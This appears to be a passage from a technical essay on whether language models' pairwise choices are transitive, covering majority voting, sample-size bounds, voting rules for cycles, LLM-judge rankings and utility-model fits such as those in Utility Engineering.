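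The agreement between the pooled rankings may not reflect moral principles. Human raters judged the physical-care violation more severe than the loyalty violation in every block. In the first block, the ratings were 3.6 and 2.8 on a five-point scale. A model could put physical care first simply because killing cats is worse than telling a rude joke. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which affects how to interpret the rankings but not whether the choices are transitive.

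### Comparison with people

Wasson and colleagues modeled their study on the human study in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues, 2025). All 28 participants in the human study satisfied both the weak condition and random preference. A model with tighter limits on error rates performed poorly.

Language models passed these two tests in 36 and 13 of the 60 sets, respectively. People seem to do far better, but the comparison favors them because researchers have to combine people's answers over repeated trials and different items, and use tests that allow for sampling error. Wasson and colleagues tested each set separately and did not allow for sampling error.

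The models' pooled results match the human ones more closely. Four of the five models passed both tests after pooling, and none passed at the 0.9 threshold, much like the human pattern. Most people also ranked physical-care violations as worst and loyalty violations as least bad. Pooling can create a fit to random preference but never destroy one, so some of the order in the human data could come from pooling too.

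### Whether reasoning helps

Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off and leave open whether reasoning would make moral choices more transitive. The most direct evidence so far comes from *Sparks of Rationality* (2026). Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked models about every pair in groups of three options and counted the groups without a cycle. They also tested three other requirements of expected-utility theory. Across several model families and sizes, models that reasoned before answering met the requirements more often than models that did not.

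This is encouraging, but the test was easier than Wasson and colleagues'. Tak and colleagues took one answer per question at temperature 0, which may not be the answer a reasoning model gives most often at normal settings. They also let models answer "Indifferent", and a model that always did so would never produce a cycle. One of their moral triples compared telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that causes a death and staying silent while someone dies. The first option is so clearly better than the other two that a cycle is unlikely.

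The improvement may also depend on whether the options have values the model can calculate. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning models tended to work out the expected value of each gamble and choose the higher one. Choices that follow fixed values like these can't form a cycle. There is no agreed formula for scoring loyalty or sanctity, so a model may weigh them differently each time it reasons. The majority choices could then form a cycle, as the adviser's did, even if each piece of reasoning followed a sensible ranking.

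A model also doesn't always follow its own reasoning. When Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-8B a choice between $20 and $30, it reasoned that it couldn't receive money and should therefore answer "Indifferent", but then chose the $30.

Other results also suggest that reasoning doesn't guarantee consistency. Chawla and colleagues found a cycle when gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, chose whom to sacrifice in an accident. It chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) cites the improvement that Tak and colleagues reported, but also forecasting tests in which models with extended reasoning gave incompatible probabilities for logically related events.

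None of these studies covers the newest models. The only evidence on Claude comes from Buchanan and Foster's portfolios, because Wasson and colleagues had to leave the model out. Upadhyay's *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?* extends the tests to film recommendations, but with four small open models.

Repeating the moral vignettes with reasoning switched on would fill the largest gap. At 100 answers per question, one block in both orders would take 4,200 answers per model, and all six blocks would take 25,200. This experiment would also work for models that return only text. The analysis would have to allow for sampling error, so it couldn't detect the tiny violations of random preference that first-token probabilities reveal. But it would measure the choices that users of reasoning models get.

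## What a majority vote over many samples recovers

A language model's answer depends partly on chance, so developers working on reasoning problems collect many answers and keep the most common one, a method called self-consistency. The employer could do the same by asking about each pair of applicants 101 times and keeping the majority choice. This makes the winner of each pair more predictable, but it doesn't create an ordering. If the model's majority choices form a cycle, taking more samples makes that cycle show up more reliably.

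### How voting changes a choice probability

Suppose a model picks A over B with probability p, and the employer takes n independent answers to the same prompt, with n odd so that there are no ties. A wins the vote if it gets more than half of the answers, which happens with probability

V(p) = Σ C(n,k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k)

where k runs from (n + 1)/2 to n, and C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. For three answers this simplifies to 3p² − 2p³. A choice probability of 0.6 becomes 0.65 in a vote over 3 answers, 0.75 over 11 and 0.98 over 101.

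V is symmetric, with V(1 − p) = 1 − V(p), because exactly one of the two options wins. It is also strictly increasing, because raising p can only turn votes for B into votes for A. These two properties mean that V preserves the majority relation, and that the voted choices satisfy weak, moderate or strong stochastic transitivity exactly when the single answers do.

Voting makes choices more decisive because of how the slope of V changes. With three or more answers, the slope is a constant times [p(1 − p)]^((n − 1)/2), which is largest at p = 1/2 and shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. V therefore bends downwards between p = 1/2 and p = 1, so it lies above the straight line V = p there. This means that an option chosen in more than half of single answers, but not all of them, wins the vote even more often. If p is exactly 1/2, V is also 1/2, however many answers the employer collects.

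An even-sized vote needs a rule for ties. If a coin flip breaks them, the last answer adds nothing, so a vote over 100 answers picks the majority option exactly as often as a vote over 99. If ties always go to the first-listed applicant, V is no longer symmetric and the guarantee fails.

Voting can help a model pass Wasson and colleagues' certainty test, as lowering the temperature can. If the model picks its more frequent choice 70% of the time in every pair, a vote over nine answers is just enough to pass.

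For models that reason before answering, majority voting is safer than lowering the temperature, because lowering the temperature can change which option wins. A majority vote over answers sampled at temperature 1 converges on the option the model chooses more often at that temperature.

Majority voting does not preserve the Bradley-Terry model, although changing the temperature does. For example, suppose a Bradley-Terry chooser has odds of 1.5 for A over B, 1.5 for B over C and 2.25 for A over C. After a vote over 11 answers, the odds are about 3.06, 3.06 and 10.5, but the model would require the last to be about 9.3, the product of the first two. The voted choice probabilities still depend only on the gaps between scores, but they no longer follow the model's logistic curve.

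Choices that come from a mixture of rankings may also stop fitting any such mixture after a majority vote. The adviser who walked to the nearest meeting place made each of the three majority choices with probability 2/3. These probabilities add up to 2, the most that any mixture of rankings allows. If the student takes the majority of three visits, each probability rises to 0.74 and the total to 2.22. No mixture of rankings could therefore produce the voted choices, even though each individual choice followed a ranking.

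All this assumes that every sample uses the same prompt. If the wording or presentation order is chosen at random for each sample, the majority vote reflects the choice probabilities averaged over those variations. Voting then makes any ordering or cycle created by the averaging look more certain.

### Why a larger vote makes a cycle clearer

Suppose two models each pick their preferred option in any pair with probability 0.6. The ordered model usually picks A over B, B over C and A over C. The cyclic model differs only in usually picking C over A. The probability that a vote on one pair finds the true majority is a.

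The ordered model's votes form a cycle if only the vote between A and C goes wrong, or if both of the others go wrong and that one doesn't. The total probability is

a²(1 − a) + a(1 − a)² = a(1 − a)

The cyclic model's votes form a cycle if all three are right, or if all three are wrong and the cycle runs backwards:

a³ + (1 − a)³ = 1 − 3a(1 − a)

| Answers per pair | Chance that a vote finds the true majority | Observed cycle, ordered model | Observed cycle, cyclic model |
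|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 24% | 28% |
| 11 | 75% | 19% | 44% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 94% |

With one answer per pair, the cyclic model is hardly more likely to produce a cycle than the ordered model. With a majority vote over 101 answers per pair, it is about 45 times as likely to produce one. Cycles that disappear as the number of answers per pair grows were probably noise, but cycles that persist need another explanation.

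Many studies of language models as judges collect too few answers per pair to tell whether a judge's true majorities form a cycle. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare summaries from eight systems, asking about each pair three times. Depending on the judge and the criterion, 33% to 67% of the documents had at least one cycle. But eight systems form 56 triples, and on average only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cyclic. With three answers per pair, the ordered model in the table would produce a cycle 23% of the time and the cyclic model 32% of the time, so an observed cycle is only weak evidence that the judge's true majorities are cyclic.

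The same arithmetic applies to questions that have a right answer. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that train on their own majority answers. They distinguish chance variation in the vote, which shrinks exponentially as the sample grows, from a wrong majority, which no number of samples can correct. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 40% of the time, a vote over 101 answers gets it right 2% of the time. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) aptly calls this kind of voting a "mode amplifier", since it strengthens the most common answer whether or not it is correct.

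A vote also hides how divided the model was, so the vote counts should accompany the winner.

### How many answers recover every winner

Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size large enough to make a wrong result unlikely. Let d be the distance between p and one half. The vote picks the wrong winner only if the observed share differs from p by at least d in the direction of one half. With n answers, the chance of that is at most e^(−2nd²).

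An ordering needs every pair to come out right. The chance of at least one wrong winner can't exceed the sum of the chances for the separate pairs. If there are m pairs and d is the smallest distance for any of them, that sum is at most m·e^(−2nd²). Keeping it below a chosen error ε requires

n ≥ ln(m/ε) / (2d²)

Seven options form 21 pairs. For a 5% error, ln(21/0.05) is about 6.04, so the requirements are:

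| Smallest distance from one half | Answers per pair | Answers in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 302 | about 6,300 |
| 0.05 | about 1,210 | about 25,400 |
| 0.001 | about 3 million | about 63 million |

Close pairs need the most samples. Halving d quadruples the number of answers needed per pair, while going from seven options to 20 at d = 0.1 raises it only from 302 to 412, although there are nine times as many pairs to ask about. For one-token answers, reading the probabilities directly takes far less compute than settling a near-tie by voting.

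The formula overestimates the number of answers needed. If all 21 pairs were at exactly 0.6, about 200 answers per pair would be enough. *Soft Tournament Equilibrium* (Alqithami, 2026) gives a similar bound with an extra factor of two, which raises the number of answers per pair from 302 to 337. The extra factor covers errors in both directions, but only an error towards one half can change a winner.

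Alqithami's bound also lets the number of answers vary by pair, which can greatly reduce the total. Suppose one of the 21 pairs is at 0.55 and the other 20 are at 0.7 or higher. The close pair requires 1,209 answers, and collecting that many for every pair takes about 25,400. Collecting only 77 for each of the other 20 pairs reduces the total to about 2,750.

Nobody knows d before sampling, but a small pilot can show which pairs look close, and the researcher can then set the number of new answers for each pair in advance. Stopping as soon as a majority looks clear would invalidate the bound, because each check is another opportunity for a false winner to appear by chance. If the researcher only needs to know whether an ordering exists, Toyoda's test can affirm that while leaving two neighbours undecided.

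### A majority ordering that the model never follows

Suppose a model follows one of three orderings, each a third of the time: BACD, ACBD or ABDC. Such mixtures are plausible, since Chawla and colleagues found that several orderings often predict a model's choices better than one. The three orderings agree on A over C, A over D and B over D. On each of the other pairs, two agree and one differs:

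| Pair | BACD | ACBD | ABDC | Choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | A | A | p(A,B) = 2/3 |
| B and C | B | C | B | p(B,C) = 2/3 |
| C and D | C | C | D | p(C,D) = 2/3 |

The majority ordering is ABCD, which isn't one of the three orderings the model follows. Enough votes will recover ABCD with near certainty.

ABCD is still a sensible summary. It is the closest compromise because it differs from each of the three orderings by one swap, while they differ from one another by two. But a model with the single ordering ABCD would give exactly the same probabilities if it made errors a third of the time on neighbouring options and never on the rest. The vote therefore can't show whether ABCD is a compromise between several orderings or a single ranking that the model applies with occasional errors.

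In other mixtures, the majority vote picks a winner that none of the orderings puts first. Suppose the orderings are BACD, CABD and DABC, again in equal parts. Each pair has a 2/3 majority, and the majority ordering is again ABCD. If the employer showed the model all four applicants at once and asked for the best, it would name B, C or D a third of the time each and never A. Applicant A may suit an employer looking for someone broadly acceptable, but an employer who wants to know whom the model would pick from the full list should ask that question instead.

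Mixtures of orderings can also produce majority results that fit no single ordering. *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (2026) cites McGarvey's 1953 theorem that any pattern of pairwise winners, however many cycles it has, is the majority result of some collection of orderings.

Combining consistent rankings often produced majority cycles in real scores from language-model judges. In *Close and Sort*, Liu, Chen and Yan (2026) used quality scores that ten judges had given to the answers of 63 systems. They formed 3,600 small contests, each with one judge, seven similar systems and five questions. On any single question, the scores ranked the systems without a cycle, apart from ties. But when Liu and colleagues counted wins over the five questions, 35% of the contests contained a majority cycle. Using more than five questions might remove many of these cycles.

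### What to do when the majorities form a cycle

Before choosing a rule for breaking a cycle, the employer should check that the cycle is real by collecting enough answers for the closest pair and repeating the test with the applicants in the other order. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites a study in which ties caused 85% to 90% of judges' transitivity violations, so near-ties will explain many cycles.

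Suppose that four applicants remain, that the employer has about 1,000 answers per pair, and that the cycle persists. The choice probabilities are:

| Pair | Probability |
|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 |
| A over C | 0.70 |
| B over C | 0.90 |
| B over D | 0.55 |
| C over D | 0.55 |
| D over A | 0.90 |

A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. Voting theory offers several ways to continue:

| Method | Result | Decision that the method adds |
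|---|---|---|
| Report the top cycle | A, B, C and D tied | To treat all four as equal for now |
| Copeland: count wins | A and B tied first, C and D tied last | To count a 55% win as much as a 90% win |
| Borda: average the shares | B, D, A, C | To let a big win over one rival offset a loss to another |
| Kemeny: overturn the least support | D, A, B, C | To overturn small majorities to save large ones |

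*Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* (2021) describes the top cycle, also called the Smith set, as the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it. When one applicant beats all the others, the group contains only that applicant. Here it contains all four, which accurately reflects the votes but doesn't determine who gets the interview slot.

A slightly stricter method can remove C. B beats C and also beats D, the only applicant C beats, so C has no win that B lacks. Alqithami describes the uncovered set, the set left after every such applicant is removed. Here it contains A, B and D. An employer who uses this method has decided that being dominated in this way disqualifies C, even though C beats D.

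Under Copeland scoring, A and B tie with two wins each. The employer could break the tie in A's favor because A beats B, or equally in B's favor because A loses very badly to D.

Borda gives B the highest average share at 0.617, followed by D at 0.600, A at 0.467 and C at 0.317. B leads because the model chooses it over C 90% of the time. If C, the last-placed applicant, withdraws, D's average rises to 0.675 and B's falls to 0.475, so D gets the interview even though the model's choices among the remaining three are unchanged.

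The Kemeny rule chooses the ordering that overturns the smallest total margin, where a majority's margin is the amount by which it exceeds one half. The ordering D, A, B, C overturns B's and C's wins over D, which have margins of 0.05 each, for a total of 0.10. The ordering A, B, C, D overturns only D's win over A, but that win has a margin of 0.40. Of all 24 orderings, D, A, B, C has the lowest total.

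Liu and colleagues use a version of Kemeny's rule that weights majorities by their log odds, which gives the same ordering here. This version selects the ordering that a single pass through the pairs is most likely to produce. That probability is 6.9% for D, A, B, C and 1.1% for A, B, C, D. This is a good reason to use the rule if the model has a true ordering and makes independent errors. In this example the model's majority choices don't form an ordering, so even the most likely ordering contradicts two of them.

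Finding the Kemeny ordering is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Short lists are still practical to solve. Liu and colleagues found exact solutions to problems with 18 options in under half a second.

The result also depends on whether the employer takes a majority vote on each pair before applying a rule. Voting first turns every share into 0 or 1. Averaging then gives Copeland's rule instead of Borda's, and Kemeny's rule becomes Slater's, which picks the ordering that contradicts the fewest majorities. That ordering is A, B, C, D, which contradicts only one. D comes last after this vote, but would come first if the employer kept the original shares.

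*p-orderings* (2025) places Slater's rule, Kemeny's rule and Ranked Pairs in one family. Ranked Pairs accepts majorities from largest to smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. Rules in this family often disagree. In Liu and colleagues' simulations of one kind of cyclic model, the ordering that contradicted the fewest majorities was not the most likely one in 15% of cases with four options and 64% of cases with 32.

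The rules differ much less when the majorities are close to an ordering. Gupta and Kumar compared the rankings from five methods with human ratings of the summaries' coherence. An exact search for the ordering with the fewest contradictions agreed with people better than counting wins did for one judge, worse for another, and equally well for the other two. Each difference was one pair of systems out of 28.

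Some researchers remove contradictory judgments and train a model on the rest. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) find groups of answers connected by cycles and rank the answers in each group by number of wins. They then discard the judgments that disagree with that ranking, about a fifth of the data. Training on the remaining data reduced the share of answers in cycles from 64% to 51%, but agreement with human raters rose by only 0.6%. *Voting with the Graph* (2025), which also filters out cycles, acknowledges that this can discard valid preferences if the cycles are genuine.

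A stable ranking can also hide a cycle, because any fixed rule applied to the same cycle returns the same ranking every time. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measured cycles and repeatability separately when three small open models ranked households for housing and patients for emergency care. Qwen2.5-7B gave the most repeatable rankings in all four data sets, yet had the most cycles in three of them. Llama 3 8B had the fewest cycles in all four and was never the most repeatable. Pokharel and colleagues point out that the priority of the people being ranked can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice about how to resolve contradictions.

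A researcher describing a model should report only the pairwise shares and the top cycle. An employer who has to pick someone needs a rule for choosing, and should set it before seeing whom it favors.

### When the ranking depends on the baseline

Comparing every pair takes many judgments, so some benchmarks compare each competitor with one fixed baseline and rank by the share of wins. AlpacaEval does this, using a language model to judge other models' answers to instructions. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the choice of baseline affects the ranking.

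Xu and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo, now an old model, as their main judge to compare the answers of 20 models. They read its preferences from token probabilities, presented each pair of answers in both orders, called the judge twice for each order and averaged the results. They then used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline, which produced 20 rankings.

Only 20% of the models had the same rank in every ranking. On average, 61% kept their place between any two rankings. Exact rank is a strict measure, since one model moving from last to first shifts all the others, and models with nearly equal win rates can swap places through sampling error. Still, a developer's model could plausibly move up the ranking just because the benchmark's baseline changed.

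Xu and colleagues found no majority cycles after averaging over all the instructions, so cycles did not cause the ranking to change with the baseline. It changed because ranking against a baseline requires strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if A beats B, then A does at least as well as B against every opponent. When this holds, all baselines give the same order except for ties. Weak stochastic transitivity doesn't guarantee the same order.

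Ranking options by how often each is chosen over a common baseline can contradict the majority ordering, as the túngara frogs' choices show. Their majority ordering of the calls is B, A, C. But they chose A over C 84% of the time and B over C only 69% of the time, so using C as the baseline puts A first, even though they usually chose B over A.

Xu and colleagues give a milder example from their own data. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o split their comparisons with each other evenly, but GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4-Turbo won 72%. The Bradley-Terry model would require those two win rates to be equal. Strong stochastic transitivity fails if the two models were exactly level or GPT-4o was slightly ahead, but not if GPT-4-Turbo was slightly ahead, and the rounded figures don't show which was the case.

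Averaging over repeated calls removed a cycle in Xu and colleagues' comparisons of language models. With one randomly chosen call per comparison, Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi 34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5 72B. The cycle disappeared when they used all four calls, as we would expect if the models have a true ordering and the cycle arose by chance.

The judge violated transitivity more often on individual instructions. With three models of similar quality, it did so on 8.45% of instructions when probabilities between 0.475 and 0.525 counted as ties, and on 2.86% without that rule. Asking the judge to reason first reduced the effect of position but roughly doubled the violations under either way of counting. Each call contained only one piece of reasoning, so some of these violations may come from taking too few samples.

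As a remedy, Xu and colleagues compared every model with every other in a round-robin tournament and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the results, which removed the arbitrary choice of a baseline. It also brought the ranking closer to Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on human votes. After a correction for answer length, the Kendall correlation, which depends on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order, rose from 82.1% to 86.3%. With 20 models, this means the two rankings agreed on four more of the 190 pairs.

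The gain may come partly from using more data, as well as from handling intransitivity better. A round robin of 20 models takes 190 comparisons for each instruction, ten times the 19 needed with a fixed baseline. Xu and colleagues developed a tournament that uses fewer comparisons by matching each new model with opponents of similar strength. The number of opponents grows only with the logarithm of the number of models, and the resulting rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as the round robin's did.

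A round robin also doesn't make the judge's preferences more transitive. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* restates the familiar result that when every competitor meets every other equally often, Bradley-Terry scores put them in the same order as their average win rates. The tournament ranking is therefore a Borda ranking, and it depends on which models take part. Adding several near-copies of one model could change the order of the others, because results against that model would then count several times.

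## Fitting a utility model to the choices

Average win rates are enough to rank the options, but researchers who fit utilities usually also want scores that reproduce how often the model picks each option and predict its choices on untested pairs. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the scores that make the recorded answers most probable.

### How maximum likelihood finds the scores

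Suppose the employer asked about each pair in the ordered case 100 times, and the model picked A over B 70 times, B over C 60 times and A over C 80 times. If s is an option's score, the Bradley-Terry model gives

p(A,B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

For any three scores, the employer can work out the probability of each recorded answer and multiply all 300 together. The product is the likelihood. Its logarithm is easier to work with, because it is a sum over the pairs:

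ln L = Σ [w(A,B) ln p(A,B) + w(B,A) ln p(B,A)]

Here w(A,B) is the number of times the model picked A over B. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) ranks chatbots from human votes by maximizing the same function with an extra term for ties.

The search can start with every score at 0, which makes every probability one half. Raising A's score makes A's wins more probable. The slope of ln L with respect to A's score is A's observed wins minus the wins that the current scores predict. A won 150 comparisons and the starting scores predict 100, so A's score should rise. C won only 60, so its score should fall. The employer keeps adjusting the scores until every option's predicted wins equal its observed wins.

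The solution is unique, up to adding the same constant to every score, because ln L has a single peak. With C's score fixed at 0, A's score is 1.33 and B's is 0.44. The fitted probabilities are 0.71 for A over B, 0.61 for B over C and 0.79 for A over C, each within a percentage point of the observed share.

The search has no finite answer if some option, or some group of options, never loses to the rest. If A had won all 200 of its comparisons, raising its score would always improve the fit slightly. This happens easily with decisive language models. If a model's choices at temperature 0 form an ordering, all the gaps between scores grow without limit. The software then reports whatever scores it had reached when it stopped, unless the researcher adds a penalty for large scores.

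A Thurstone model uses the same likelihood with a different formula for the probabilities:

p(A,B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B)))

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of an option's utility. Fitting the variances as well as the means requires two parameters per option instead of one. The likelihood may then have more than one peak, so different starting points can lead to different estimates.

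### What the scores mean

Only the differences between scores matter, because adding 5 to every score leaves every fitted probability unchanged. Researchers therefore have to choose a zero point, and Ameli and colleagues make the scores average zero. A negative score means only that the option scored below the chosen zero point, not that the model dislikes it.

The Bradley-Terry formula fixes the unit of utility, so a gap of 1 between two options always means odds of about 2.7 to 1. In a Thurstone model with free variances, the unit is arbitrary. Doubling every mean and quadrupling every variance leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a gap of 2 can't be interpreted without the variances. Ameli and colleagues point out that if the noise can also be correlated between options, many sets of correlations fit equally well, and the choices determine only the variance of each difference in utility.

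If one language model's Bradley-Terry scores span a wider range than another's, the cause may be a lower sampling temperature rather than stronger preferences. For one-token answers, halving the temperature doubles every gap between scores.

The order of the scores is not arbitrary in this way, because the option with the higher score, or the higher mean, always has a fitted probability above one half of being chosen over the other. The output is therefore always an ordering, perhaps with ties. Whatever the data look like, a Bradley-Terry fit satisfies strong stochastic transitivity and a Thurstone fit satisfies moderate stochastic transitivity. Ameli and colleagues explicitly list stochastic transitivity among the axioms that a ranking model must satisfy. That is sensible for publishing a leaderboard, but a fit that assumes the axiom can't be evidence for it.

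### Utilities for 500 outcomes

The best-known study to fit utilities to a language model's choices is *Utility Engineering*, which Mazeika and colleagues released in February 2025. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They then asked 23 models, all now old, which of two outcomes they would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

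The outcomes form 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues tested 8,965 of them, or 7%, and took 20 answers per pair at temperature 1, ten in each presentation order. They first fitted a Thurstone model to a random selection of pairs in which every outcome appeared twice. They then added pairs in batches of 500, favoring pairs whose outcomes had similar scores and few comparisons so far, and refitted the model after each batch. The final fit had 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each outcome.

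They tested the fit on randomly chosen pairs that had been left out of it. For each pair, they checked whether the language model had more often picked the outcome with the higher fitted probability. GPT-4o had done so for 92.0% of the pairs. The same procedure applied to coin flips gave 50.3%.

Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Models with higher scores had more accurate fitted utilities (a correlation of 0.76) and fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.79 on a logarithmic scale). Mazeika and colleagues write that the cycle rate fell below 1% for the largest models, though their figure for GPT-4o works out at about 2.5%. Their coin flips produced cycles about 33% of the time instead of the expected 25%, so these rates may not be comparable with those from other studies.

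Part of this trend may come from decisiveness, since Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were also much more decisive. If a small model followed a perfect ordering only 60% of the time on each pair, then with 20 answers per pair, even the true ordering would match the majority answer on only about 81% of pairs, counting each tie as half a match. About 15% of triples would appear to form cycles. Some of the smaller models may therefore have had orderings that 20 answers per pair could not reveal.

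### Position as a sign of indifference

Mazeika and colleagues averaged the two presentation orders and justified this with an example. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. At $10,000 it picked the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it picked the car in both. The researchers conclude that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Averaging turns such answers into an even split, which is how a utility model represents indifference.

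The example shows that a strong position effect on one pair is compatible with orderly choices on others. But a fixed bias towards "A" that expresses nothing would produce the same pattern, since it would decide close choices and be outweighed in lopsided ones. Mazeika and colleagues also found that averaging improved the fit for many models. That doesn't show whether the position effect is such a bias, because averaging removes an influence that no utility function over outcomes can represent, whatever its cause.

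### The case for emergent value systems

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems that nobody programmed into them and that become more coherent with scale. They consider a model to have values if one utility function accounts for its choices over a wide range of outcomes.

The best evidence for this is how few numbers are needed to predict the choices. Describing a model that settled each pair separately would take 124,750 numbers. Mazeika and colleagues used 1,000, estimated from 7% of the pairs, and predicted about nine in ten of the winners in pairs left out of the fit. Unrelated choices can't be predicted this way, as the coin flips confirm. An outcome that wins against some rivals must therefore tend to win against others, since the fitting method can't create that regularity in pairs it didn't use.

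The fitted utilities of different models became more similar as capability rose, although each fit used only one model's choices. This supports the fits, because fits to noise would not agree with one another. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the similarity comes from overlapping training data.

They also trained linear probes, simple formulas that read a model's internal activations. The probes had to predict an outcome's mean and variance while the model read that outcome alone, with no rival in the prompt. For small models the resulting predictions of choices were near chance, but for large ones they were almost as accurate as the full fit. So the activations of a large model contain information about how an outcome will fare before any comparison takes place. (Whether the utilities also predict what models do in open-ended tasks is a separate question.)

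I can't explain these results well without a substantial common ordering, but it is much less clear how fine that ordering is. Suppose a model sorts the 500 outcomes into six equal groups, from disasters to triumphs, and always picks the outcome from the better group. Within a group, it always picks the same winner for a given pair, but the winners follow no order. About one random pair in six falls within a group, and a ranking would predict about half of those correctly, so the held-out accuracy would be about 92%. Only about 0.7% of triples would form cycles.

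GPT-4o's choices are probably more ordered than that, but its accuracy alone can't show it. The test pairs were random, so many of them paired a very good outcome with a mediocre or terrible one, whereas the procedure for choosing training pairs favored outcomes with similar utilities. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs with small and large utility gaps would resolve much of this uncertainty.

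Mazeika and colleagues derived the study's most quoted findings, such as that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, from separate fits to numbers of lives saved. The options in those fits are much more alike than a kayak and an asteroid, so the 92% figure is little evidence of how orderly those choices are.

### Three choosers with the same scores

Suppose a language model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 0.9. Each option wins 90% of the time against one rival and 10% against the other, so all three have the same number of wins. A Bradley-Terry fit must match those totals, so it gives all three the same score. The fitted probabilities are therefore all one half, as if the language model were indifferent, although it makes the same choice 90% of the time on every pair.

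Two very different choosers get the same scores:

| Chooser | p(A,B) | p(B,C) | p(C,A) | Fitted probability for each pair | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Follows ABC half the time and CBA half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cycles | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Comparing the fitted and observed probabilities reveals the cycle. It can't distinguish the coin-flipping chooser from the one with two opposite orderings, because their choice probabilities are identical. Models with several orderings can help tell them apart, but they need information beyond the pairwise shares.

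A Thurstone model with free variances can fit one pair in the cycle exactly. If C has a very large variance, its comparisons with A and B both come out near one half, and the means of A and B can then be set to reproduce p(A,B) = 0.9. This gets two pairs wrong, which is a better fit than getting all three wrong. Giving A or B the large variance instead would fit just as well, so the starting point of the search determines which option looks noisy and which of the other two looks better. A high fitted variance may therefore be a sign of a cycle, though it is usually interpreted as the language model's uncertainty about how good the option is.

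Asking about some pairs more often than others can also create a winner. Suppose the researcher asks the cyclic model about A and B 300 times and about the other two pairs 100 times each. Equal scores no longer match the win totals, because A's good result against B now counts three times as much. The Bradley-Terry fit ranks the options A, C, B and predicts that A will beat C 62% of the time, although C actually beats A 90% of the time. If the Bradley-Terry model were correct, asking about some pairs more often would only make the scores more precise. When it is wrong, the scores also depend on how often each pair is asked about. This problem affects any method that picks new pairs according to the scores so far.

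### Why high accuracy can miss a cycle at the top

Suppose the employer has ten applicants, and the model's majority choices fit a single ranking except that the top three applicants form a cycle. A ranking can match at most 44 of the 45 pairwise choices, or 98%, by putting those three first in an order that follows the cycle. Only one of the 120 triples is cyclic, or less than 1%. Both figures look excellent, even though no applicant beats all the others and the employer needed to find one who does.

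Conversely, a fit can get every winner right and every probability wrong. Suppose a model picks A over B and B over C 95% of the time each, but A over C only 55% of the time. A Bradley-Terry fit reproduces the majority ordering A, B, C, so its accuracy on majority choices is 100%. But the fitted probabilities are 68%, 68% and 82%, which makes the preference for A over C the strongest of the three when it is actually the weakest.

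More data doesn't always reduce a utility model's error. Shah and colleagues prove that, for any number of options from four up, some strongly transitive choice probabilities are at least a fixed distance from every model based on score gaps, whatever curve turns the gaps into probabilities. In their simulations with such probabilities, the error of a Thurstone fit stayed roughly level as they added options and comparisons, while that of a less restrictive method kept falling.

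In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) fitted a Thurstone model to GPT-5.1's choices between pairs of teaching scenarios. The 144 scenarios were written in German and based on principles that a panel of educators had rated. The study collected ten answers for each of the 10,296 possible pairs, five in each presentation order. Only 22 of 10,000 randomly chosen triples formed cycles, and the fitted model agreed with the observed choice for 9,554 pairs (92.79%).

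The study doesn't report a test on unseen pairs, but this matters less than usual because about 36 pairs per fitted parameter leave little room for overfitting. The baseline is a bigger concern. Each principle appeared in three versions, one that followed it, one that was neutral and one that contradicted it. If a language model only sorted the scenarios into those three groups and chose at random within them, a ranking would still predict about 84% of its choices. But about 2.7% of triples would then be cyclic, twelve times the observed rate, so GPT-5.1's choices must be considerably more orderly than that.

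The accuracy figure is hard to interpret because 1,018 pairs split five to five and so had no winner to predict. Only 9,278 pairs had a winner, but Autenrieth counts 9,554 pairs as correct, so at least 276 of those must be ties. On the pairs that had a winner, the accuracy could be anywhere from 92% to 100%.

A cycle rate of 0.22% could still matter, because the 144 scenarios form 487,344 triples, of which about 1,070 would be cyclic. Some of these cycles are surely sampling noise, since each pair has only ten answers. It would be useful to know whether the rest are spread evenly over the ranking or concentrated among the top scenarios.

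### Checking the fit

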